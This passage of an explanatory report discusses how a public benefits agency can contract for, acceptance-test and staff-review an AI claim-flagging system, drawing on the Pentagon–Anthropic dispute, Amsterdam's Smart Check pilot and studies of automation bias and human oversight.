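The government argues that it should not have to depend on a supplier that can limit what it does. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative law blog, describes the concern as restrictions interfering with essential military operations. The government also argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is itself a security risk. There is also a democratic argument for the government's position, since voters can remove a government that misuses a lawful power but have no such control over a software company.

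Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises Anthropic's latest petition, in which the company argues that the Pentagon has exceeded its powers. Anthropic says the government could now use this label against any contractor, without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the Pentagon did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

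The courts have split over the designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands unless the full court agrees to rehear the case.

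The September ruling concerns the Pentagon's power to apply the label. It doesn't establish that a developer may never restrict government use. A public body that dislikes a developer's conditions can usually buy from someone else, but the label also limits what other companies may use. If labelling becomes a normal response to such conditions, developers may be less willing to tell public bodies which uses they consider unsafe, and buyers would lose some of the evidence they most need before signing.

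The Pentagon's worry about control is still reasonable, and the benefits agency has the same worry on a smaller scale. The agency's contract could fix the version in use and prevent the supplier from changing or disabling the system without notice. The exit terms should also cover the possibility that the government bans the developer of a model the supplier rents. The agency might then have to replace the model within weeks while still receiving about 2,000 new claims a week.

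## Testing the system on the public body's own cases

A good contract gives the benefits agency the right to test the flagging system, but someone at the agency still has to test it. In acceptance testing, the buyer checks for itself, before relying on a system, that it meets limits the buyer has set.

CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a post on a UK government digital blog, distinguishes evaluating the model from testing the system, including the infrastructure and interfaces around it. The agency needs both. A model that scores claims well on a data scientist's laptop might score them badly in the office because the case-management software sends it each claimant's previous address. The agency should therefore test with the data feed, software version and flagging threshold it intends to use.

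### Setting up the test

The agency wants to find claims with a serious error or fraud, so it first has to decide how large an error counts as serious. To establish the correct result for each test claim, two experienced caseworkers could then examine it separately, without seeing the system's score, and a third could settle any disagreement. The agency should record how often the first two disagree, since it can't expect the system to agree with caseworkers more often than they agree with each other.

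Using labels that are already in the files takes less work, but they may be wrong. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) had a language model search 2,977 incident logs from a British police force for signs of mental ill health and three other problems. The force's control-room staff had marked 358 of the logs as involving mental ill health. The model found no evidence of it in 121 of these, and found strong evidence in 220 logs that staff had not marked. When the researchers read a selection, many of the marked logs in which the model had found no evidence turned out to be prank calls, dropped calls or traffic incidents. Staff may have known something that wasn't in the log, but a tester who treated their marks as correct answers would have counted accurate readings of the logs as errors.

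The agency next needs a random sample of all claims, like the one DWP uses to estimate national error. Claims that caseworkers have already investigated are a poor choice because staff chose them for looking suspicious. The agency should then add extra claims from small groups, and correct for these additions when it calculates the overall result. Suppose it tests 1,000 correct claims from disabled people and 1,000 from everyone else, and finds false positive rates of 9% and 4%. The simple average is 6.5%, but if disabled people make only a fifth of all correct claims, the overall rate is 5%.

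Adding extra bad claims is harder, because nobody knows which claims are bad until a caseworker has checked them. The agency could include frauds from old investigations, but it should report the results on them separately, because they are the kinds of fraud it already knew how to find.

The agency must write down its acceptance limits before anyone sees the results. Its table of duties already includes two: the system must flag fewer than one in ten correct claims, and the false positive rate for disabled claimants must be at most one percentage point above the rate for others. A system that never flagged anyone would pass both, so the agency also needs a minimum for the share of incorrect claims caught, such as 75%. If it set that minimum after testing, an official who had seen a result of 74% could easily persuade themselves that 70% had always been enough. Yorke points out that the EU's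 AI Act requires testers of high-risk systems to use measures and thresholds defined in advance.

The agency should test its present method, and any simpler rule it is considering, on the same claims as the system, with each selecting the same number of files for review. Otherwise a method can appear better at finding errors just because it selects more files. If the system includes a language model, the testers should also run every claim several times with nothing changed, because the answers may differ.

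The test report should list every claim the testers left out and explain why. If the system can't read handwritten letters and the testers drop the claims that contain them, the results don't apply to people who write by hand.

### What the agency's results mean

Suppose the system catches 80% of the bad claims and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Over a year, that would give these totals:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
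|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error or fraud | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| No serious error or fraud | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,500 flags, 4,900 (about 75%) are wrong. Good claims outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so flagging a small percentage of the good claims produces more flags than catching most of the bad ones.

The system gives the right answer on 94,700 of the 100,000 claims. Its accuracy of 94.7% is lower than the 98% it would score by flagging nobody. A missed fraud and a needless pause lower accuracy by the same amount, and most of the score comes from leaving ordinary claims alone.

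The system is still much better than chance, since caseworkers who opened 6,500 claims at random would find about 130 bad ones instead of 1,600. But as long as every flag pauses a payment, about three people with correct claims temporarily lose their money for each bad claim the agency finds.

The share of wrong flags also depends on how common bad claims are in the test. If 20% of the claims were bad instead of 2%, the same system would flag 20,000 claims, and only 4,000 of those flags, or 20%, would be wrong. A supplier could get this result honestly by testing on a batch of suspicious claims. The agency should therefore first ask what proportion of the supplier's test claims were bad.

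An average can also hide a difference between groups. The 5% false positive rate could be made up like this:

| | Correct claims | False positive rate | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled claimants | 19,600 | 9% | 1,764 |
| Other claimants | 78,400 | 4% | 3,136 |
| All | 98,000 | 5% | 4,900 |

Disabled people make 20% of the correct claims here but receive 36% of the wrong flags. The system stays within the one-in-ten limit for both groups but far exceeds the limit on the difference between them. If the agency had set only the first limit, it would have accepted the system.

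Finding such a gap takes more claims than many officials would expect. A random sample of 1,000 claims contains only about 20 bad ones. If the system catches 16 of those 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. When both groups' false positive rates are near 5%, the agency needs about 3,650 correct claims from each group to measure the difference to within one percentage point. A random sample as large as DWP's, about 12,900 claims, would contain only about 2,500 correct claims from this agency's disabled claimants. A small council may never have enough cases. It could pool its results with other councils that use the same system, or admit that it can detect only large differences.

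A test with no failures can also mislead. Suppose the agency tries 300 claims to see whether the system ever mixes up two people's records, and it never does. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a clean run of 300 still allows a failure rate of about 1%, which at this agency would be 1,000 claims a year. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. The trials must also be separate, realistic cases, because running one claim 300 times tests only that claim.

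### One model, eight set-ups

Besides comparing official documents, Yorke ran an experiment that shows how much a test result can depend on choices testers may not think to report. The task was to assign one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that MPs had asked the British prime minister between 1997 and 2008. Researchers on an academic project had already labelled the questions by hand, and Yorke measured accuracy as agreement with their labels. Yorke used OpenAI's GPT-4o in eight set-ups that an organisation could reasonably choose. Some included worked examples, some asked the model to reason before answering, and one specified the historical period.

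The set-ups produced different labels for 291 (24.3%) of the 1,199 questions that all of them labelled. Yet their accuracy was similar, ranging from 68.2% to 70.3%, with no statistically significant differences. If these questions had been benefit claims, the outcome for about a quarter of claimants could have depended on how someone had written the prompt, and no one could have seen this from the accuracy figures alone.

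Yorke also ran the default set-up five times without changing anything. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of the labels, and 65 questions changed label at least once. The model's randomness setting was zero for all five runs, so repeat runs are needed even when a supplier says it has turned randomness off.

Agreement between set-ups did not prove an answer right either. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label but the human coders had given a different one. The coders were not necessarily right, because a question can have more than one defensible label. For example, the coders and five of the set-ups filed a 2006 question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, while the other three set-ups chose social welfare. But copies of one model tend to share its mistakes, so asking the same model eight times does not give an agency eight independent opinions.

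The experiment also shows that excluding questions can raise measured accuracy. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all the set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed. The exclusions fell unevenly across topics and removed half of the questions about public lands. A supplier could improve its score in the same way by leaving out "unclear cases".

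The last part of the experiment examined a common safeguard, sending uncertain outputs to a person. In every set-up, Yorke flagged any answer that the model scored below 0.99. In the default set-up, this sent 36.0% of answers for review, and the remaining answers were 83.6% accurate. When the model reasoned step by step, only 0.9% went for review, and the remaining answers were hardly more accurate than the full set. Across the eight set-ups, the share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, or from 900 to 41,000 files at 100,000 claims a year. Yorke did not test whether reviewers would have caught the errors.

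These percentages don't carry over to a system that an agency buys today. They come from one task and one OpenAI model released in 2024, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones. Yorke ran 17 set-ups, but labels and scores survive for only eight, because most of the raw data was lost when the cloud environment holding it was deleted. The repeat runs took place five months after the main experiment, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between. The scores are also doubtful where the model reasoned first, because the method may have read a score from before the final answer. That might explain the 0.9%. The checks need few resources, though, and the agency can repeat them on whatever model its supplier uses.

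### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed most of these steps with a system for screening welfare applications, and abandoned it after a live pilot. The fullest accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Both draw on an investigation for which the city gave journalists the model and its documentation, and ran their tests on its confidential data.

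The system, Smart Check, gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them.

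The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

It then had to decide what fairness meant. These are the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
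|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests the opposite. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a respectable reason, but the gap on this measure is only 4 percentage points, compared with 18 on the false positive rate. The false positive rate is closer to what an honest applicant would want to know, which is how likely they are to be flagged if they've done nothing wrong.

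Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few public bodies do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

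The data scientists then changed how much weight each past case had in the training data. Among people with real problems in their applications, for example, non-Western cases counted for less and Western ones for more. The difference by nationality almost disappeared. In internal tests, the system was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the change had widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked for.

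The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model was meant to flag fewer people than the old process, but it flagged more and was no better at picking out the applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later explained that he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to refine the model, but accepted that the city could not say "definitely" that it wasn't discriminating.

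Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The extra flags probably came from a threshold that was too low for real applicants, who had far fewer problems than the people in the training data. Raising the threshold would have been easy but might not have removed the bias, some of which may have been chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, which is also a difference of 22%. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women identically. The pilot of 1,600 applications raised a serious doubt about the model but was too small to resolve it.

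The accounts also disagree about how the city compared the model with its caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results, and a change in who was applying could have affected that comparison.

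The benefits agency could avoid this problem by running its system on new claims for a few months without showing anyone the flags, while caseworkers carry on as before. Nobody would lose a payment because of a flag. Afterwards, caseworkers would check a random sample of all the claims, and the agency could compare the system with the caseworkers' usual method on the same people.

Better testing would not have satisfied everyone. In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had called for an end to the project, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead and spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. It then returned to the caseworkers' process, which its own analysis had found to be biased. This doesn't show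 that the city should have kept the model, which was also biased and had no demonstrated advantage.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, marks Smart Check as out of use. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists as an advantage that the model can judge better than a staff member which applications need investigating. That was the finding before the pilot, and the pilot contradicted it. An agency that publishes test results should replace them when a later test contradicts them.

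### Whether general-purpose models make testing uninformative

Smart Check answered a single type of question with a single type of answer, so the city could count the system's mistakes. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that general-purpose models have removed the conditions that made such counting possible. Their argument focuses on policing, but they expect the same failure in other public services.

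Their argument starts with how people build narrow systems. A team that wants to predict which applications contain errors has to define an error, collect examples with known answers and measure how far the model falls short. This work produces most of what a tester needs. Someone who wants a general-purpose model to do the same job only has to write a prompt, so testing becomes optional and nobody has to decide what a right answer would look like.

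They also think that there is often no right answer to test against. Every sentence in a summary can be true while the whole is misleading, because the model left something out or gave it too little emphasis. Bias may lie in the choice of words, such as calling one group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed", which comparing error rates would not reveal. Because the tasks are so varied, a good result in one office is weak evidence that the system will work well in another, and a new version of the model may behave differently.

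Relins and Birks conclude that public bodies should prefer narrow tools where these would work, and that police forces should pause operational use of general-purpose models until there are test methods and findings for each kind of task. They also want an independent regulator with the power to decide when the evidence is good enough.

They are right that prompting lets an organisation skip the thinking that building a system used to require. But a public body has to approve only a particular use of a model, not everything it could write, so their claim that accuracy can't be quantified over unbounded outputs matters less than it seems. If the benefits agency uses a language model only to answer whether a letter reports a change of address, it can count the errors just as Amsterdam did.

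In their own study of police logs, for example, the logs had to stay in a protected research environment with limited computing power for security reasons, so they used a small Llama 3 model trained for the task. They ran it five times on each piece of text for each of the four problems, and a person reviewed 250 pieces. When the model found no evidence of a problem, the reviewer agreed more than 96% of the time. But the model overreported problems overall, for instance by treating a hotel stay as homelessness. It flagged substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents, which fell to 5.0% after correction.

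Relins and Birks concluded that the corrected totals were defensible but that the labels on individual incidents were too unreliable for decisions about particular people. The police force could therefore tell from the test which use to accept and which to refuse, although the test took a great deal of work. Only one reviewer checked the labels. The model was also far weaker than the best ones available, so its error rates may not apply to a stronger system.

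Testers can measure some kinds of bias too. In an earlier study, *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2024) changed the race or gender of people described in Boston police reports and left the rest of the text alone. The changes had very little effect on the models' labels beyond what chance would produce. This doesn't rule out bias in free text, which is the harder problem. But the benefits agency could use the same method on letters its system drafts. It would change only the claimant's name and ask readers who don't know about the change to compare the tone. This would be slow, and a few hundred pairs would reveal a large difference but not a subtle one.

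The accuracy of open-ended answers can also be partly measured. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, built a set of 22,066 questions and answers from the British government's website, covering subjects such as benefits, tax and immigration. They tested 11 models by checking their answers against the official information. Performance varied a lot, and the models rarely declined to answer, so someone asking whether they qualify for a benefit could get a wrong answer when the model should have declined. A language model wrote both the questions and the reference answers, and people checked only a sample of 100 pairs. The reference answers will also go out of date as policy changes. An agency planning a chatbot could use the set to rule out weak models, then write its own questions from real enquiries.

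To test summaries, the agency could have two caseworkers list the facts that matter in each of 200 medical letters before they see the model's summary. They could then count how many of those facts are missing from the summary and how many of the summary's claims have no basis in the letter. This wouldn't settle every argument about emphasis, so the agency could also give some caseworkers the summaries and others the full letters, and see whether they reach different decisions.

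There is less evidence on how well recent models apply benefits-style rules, and the most detailed study comes from a company with a competing product. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on 225 invented cases with rules about immigration, insurance and spacecraft certification. The leading models correctly decided all 43 cases about an English-language requirement, but 43 cases without an error are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 7%.

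The models did worse on exceptions to exceptions. For example, a benefits rule might require two years' residence but exempt refugees, except those whose refugee status has ended. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right and wrongly rejected the other seven. When the researchers ran those seven cases ten times each, the model was wrong all 70 times, so a check for consistent answers would have made it look reliable. A prompt meant to fix the errors reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

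A month later, most of the errors had gone, although the model had the same name and nobody had announced a new version. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 similarly improved from 96.6% to 100% on the insurance cases. Simpson and colleagues use these changes to argue for their own approach, in which a language model helps write the rules and conventional software applies them. They have a commercial interest in this approach, but their argument is sensible for fixed eligibility rules. The improvement also suggests that weaknesses in these models may not last long, and newer models have since replaced both of them. But if the agency had tested the model in March, its results would have been out of date by April, and it would not have known whether the model had got better or worse.

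That supports Relins and Birks's point that test results go out of date. Their preference for narrow tools has less support, since Smart Check was narrow and passed its early tests but failed in use. The case for an independent regulator is stronger, if only because few councils could find thousands of suitable claims or the staff to check them, whereas a national body could do this once for many councils.

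The evidence doesn't justify a pause on every operational use of AI in policing. It would treat a tool that estimates how many incidents involve mental ill health, and whose errors are measured and corrected, the same as one that decides which caller gets help first. It would be better to require a separate test for each use before it starts. To write that test, a force would have to be able to say what a correct output would be.

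## Making staff review of AI outputs effective

Based on the agency's test results, about three-quarters of the system's flags would be wrong, and the agency is counting on its caseworkers to catch them. Its table of duties requires caseworkers only to open each flagged file within ten working days. A caseworker who opened a file for two minutes and agreed with the flag would meet that duty.

### What a reviewer needs

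Reviewers need information that didn't come from the system. If the screen shows only the income figure the system used, a caseworker can't discover that it belongs to another person with the same name. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved with AI in British public services. They report a near miss of this kind, in which a social worker found an error in a summary by Microsoft's Copilot through their own reading.

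Caseworkers also need enough time and skill to decide the claim without the system, and the authority to restart a payment themselves. Disagreeing with the system mustn't count against them. An agency can penalise disagreement without meaning to, for example by judging caseworkers on how much money they save, or by requiring a written justification to clear a flag but only a click to uphold one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

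Some of these conditions belong in the contract. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that buyers specify how staff can override the system, require it to log both the recommendation and the final decision, and limit the mental load on users. Representative users would then check that the system meets these requirements before the buyer accepts it. This check matters because a supplier can provide an override button that nobody has time to use. The proposal is sensible, but its effects are untested.

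### Over-reliance, selective agreement and misplaced blame

Over-reliance, which researchers often call automation bias, means accepting a system's output without checking it properly. A caseworker might uphold a flag even though the payslips contradict it, or miss an obvious error in another claim because the system didn't flag it.

Selective agreement means accepting an output mainly when it fits what the reviewer already believes. A caseworker who distrusts self-employed people might uphold every flag on them but clear flags on other claimants when the evidence is the same. This caseworker would often disagree with the system, so a manager checking only for over-reliance would see nothing wrong.

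The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a different problem, in which a person takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The Parliament Magazine describes an extreme case from 2018, when a self-driving car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, which was too late for anyone to act on the warning. The benefits agency would create the same problem if it gave caseworkers five minutes per file and then disciplined one of them for missing something on page 40.

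### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the best-known case against relying on reviewers. It surveys 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that staff can use discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

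Green argues that all three approaches assume abilities that people often lack. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Discretion helps only if people can tell when the system is wrong, and he cites many studies in which they couldn't. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Policies on meaningful oversight usually call for explanations and training, but explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and training reduces over-reliance without eliminating it.

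Reviewing AI outputs is also awkward because an agency buys a system that is supposed to predict better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green thinks spotting bad predictions can be harder than making the prediction from scratch. He also objects to relying on frequent overrides, arguing that an agency that expects staff to correct a system constantly should improve the system or stop using it.

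His second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a poor system look safe to adopt and leaves junior staff to take the blame. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the three companies behind the technology blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but the chief and the companies had decided to use the system.

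Green wants agencies to prove that oversight works before they rely on it. For high-stakes decisions, an agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable. It would then test how people work with the algorithm, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it, and plan how to monitor how staff use it after launch. Finally, it would have to publish the report and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. None of the policies he surveyed required agencies to test people and the algorithm together before use.

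### Experiments and field studies

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether reviewers prevent discrimination. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs applying for a job or a loan. The researchers randomly gave participants no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Participants knew which kind they had, and their pay depended partly on the applicants' performance.

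Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Neither had much influence. Participants chose the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, even when its overall grades differed by two points. But this was enough to change the gender bias in their choices. Without AI, participants favoured women. The fair AI removed that bias, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women. The fair AI did not remove the bias by nationality.

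Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. They also found that those preferences influenced decisions just as much when people had no AI as when they had either AI, so the experiment is better evidence that prejudice persists despite AI advice than that the advice makes it worse. The task was also artificial, since the "job" was adding up numbers and participants had no files to examine. In later interviews, some participants asked for guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right, both of which the benefits agency could easily provide.

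Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested over-reliance and selective agreement separately in experiments published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it if they believed it came from an algorithm than if they believed it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. A replication with Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made the officials more careful.

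In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 real cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge decided whether to release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail. In a random selection of these cases, the judge received a risk assessment that used the person's age and criminal history to recommend cash bail or release.

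The judge's decisions matched the assessment's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. So the assessment changed some decisions, but it did not reduce the judge's error rate. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because they would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a crime if released. These results are a good argument against replacing the judge, but they offer little support for buying the assessment. They are also based on interim data from a single county.

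The most encouraging field evidence comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's software displayed a "mandatory" label when a family's score was high enough, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Because of a technical fault, some scores shown between August 2016 and December 2017 were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

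Staff investigated 57% of the calls wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all calls with that label. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The first result is more worrying for the benefits agency, because its main problem is people whom the system flags by mistake. Even in Allegheny, staff still investigated most of the calls wrongly labelled mandatory. However, the true score was also only a prediction, so some of those investigations may have been justified.

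De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the hotline helped. Staff could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records, some of which the software had misread. They had time to do so, and they had learned the job before the software arrived. The researchers could not test which of these mattered most. If experience without the software was the main reason, the benefits agency should worry about caseworkers it hires next year, and might have them decide some unflagged claims on their own every month.

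### Newer studies with language models

A language model can give a written argument for its answer, which might help or mislead a reviewer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both effects. With a model's help, the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model cited a source that supported its answer, the physicians accepted more of its correct advice (77%, up from 34%) but resisted less of its incorrect advice (35%, down from 92%). A flag that cites a claimant's bank statement could have the same effect on a caseworker, so the caseworker has to open the statement and also look for evidence against the flag.

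Adding a person doesn't guarantee more accurate results than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 managed patients' care better than physicians without it, but took longer and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial on diagnosis had a similar result. A public body may still need a person to decide, because the law may require it or because claimants should be able to put their case to someone. But it shouldn't promise that this will reduce errors unless it has measured the effect.

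The study closest to benefits work tested a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions about American programmes such as Medicaid. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average in a randomised trial. Caseworkers from Los Angeles charities answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and the researchers varied how often the chatbot's suggestions were right. Caseworkers without suggestions averaged 49%, while those whose suggestions were at least 96% accurate scored 27 points more, or about 76%. This second group still rejected many correct suggestions, so an agency that trains its staff only to be suspicious of AI could lose some of the benefit.

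In a 14-week pilot that followed, caseworkers used the chatbot less over time. Nava PBC, which built the chatbot, took part in the evaluation with researchers from Georgetown and Cornell Tech, so an independent repeat would be useful, particularly one that tests caseworkers on real files.

### How much review the agency needs

The agency expects 6,500 flags a year, or 26 a day over 250 working days. If a proper review takes an hour and a half, the agency needs 39 hours of review a day, or six caseworkers each reviewing for six and a half hours. With only two, each file would get half an hour.

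Having too few reviewers also makes claimants wait longer. If staff can finish 20 files a day, the backlog grows by six a day. After about seven weeks it reaches 200 files, which is ten days' work, and from then on the agency exceeds its own time limit for opening them. Every claimant in the queue goes without money during the wait, including the 4,900 a year the system wrongly flags.

Suppose staff clear 2,940 (60%) of those 4,900 wrong flags. The other 1,960 people still wrongly lose their benefit. Even if staff uphold all 1,600 correct flags, 1,960 of the 3,560 people they penalise, or 55%, have done nothing wrong. The next table shows how many people the agency would wrongly penalise each year if the staff or the system improved.

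| Share of wrong flags that staff clear | System wrongly flags 5% of correct claims | System wrongly flags 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,960 | 980 |
| 80% | 980 | 490 |
| 90% | 490 | 245 |

Halving the system's false positive rate protects as many people as raising the clearance rate from 60% to 80%. It also spares 2,450 people the wait and cuts the files to review from 26 a day to about 16. The agency should therefore ask the supplier to improve the system before hiring more reviewers, though it may need both.

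Sending staff only the model's uncertain outputs would reduce their workload, but in Yorke's experiment this method selected between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up. An AI monitor might also check some files, but the agency would have to test the monitor as carefully as it tests the caseworkers.

### Measuring the reviewers

Many organisations track how often staff override the system, which is easy to count but is a poor measure of review quality. A team that cleared 60% of the wrong flags and upheld all the correct ones would override 45% of flags and wrongly penalise about 1,960 people. A team that cleared 45% of flags at random would have the same override rate but wrongly penalise about 2,680 people.

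Planted errors are more informative. The agency takes copies of old claims whose correct result it already knows, attaches realistic flags and mixes the copies into the day's work. No claimant is waiting on these files, and the reviewers don't know which ones they are. Some of the flags should be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who cleared every flag would get a perfect score. The agency then reports the share of wrong flags that reviewers cleared and the share of correct flags that they upheld.

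If the agency planted 25 wrong flags a month, it would have 300 after a year, for under 5% more work. If staff cleared 60% of them, the true rate would probably be between about 54% and 66%. A single caseworker's result from 20 of these files could easily be off by 20 percentage points, so the agency shouldn't use these results to rank or punish people. Staff who fear the test may also start looking for planted files instead of errors.

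Planted files can only contain errors the agency already knows about, so the agency also needs blind re-review of real decisions. A second caseworker decides a random sample of finished claims again, without seeing the flag, the score or the first decision. The sample should include claims the system never flagged, because otherwise the second caseworker would know that the system had flagged every file. The agency settles disagreements as it did in the acceptance test, and pays back anyone it has wrongly penalised.

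The agency should break down both results by claimant group to look for selective agreement, which no single caseworker could see from their own files. If staff clear only 50% of wrong flags on disabled claimants but 70% of those on other claimants, the review is adding to the unfairness of the flags.

The agency can use the same files to test ways to improve review. One is to have caseworkers record a provisional decision before they see the system's output, which reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The agency could randomly assign half the files to this method and half to the present one. It would know within months whether the extra step was worth the time.

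### Where the evidence supports review

Many of the discouraging experiments on staff review didn't test real staff doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did realistic work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the question, and the physicians who trusted wrong but well-sourced advice were experts too. Still, these results are a reason to doubt the first step of Green's testing plan. Members of the public in a laboratory may do worse than trained caseworkers, so the benefits agency should test its own caseworkers.

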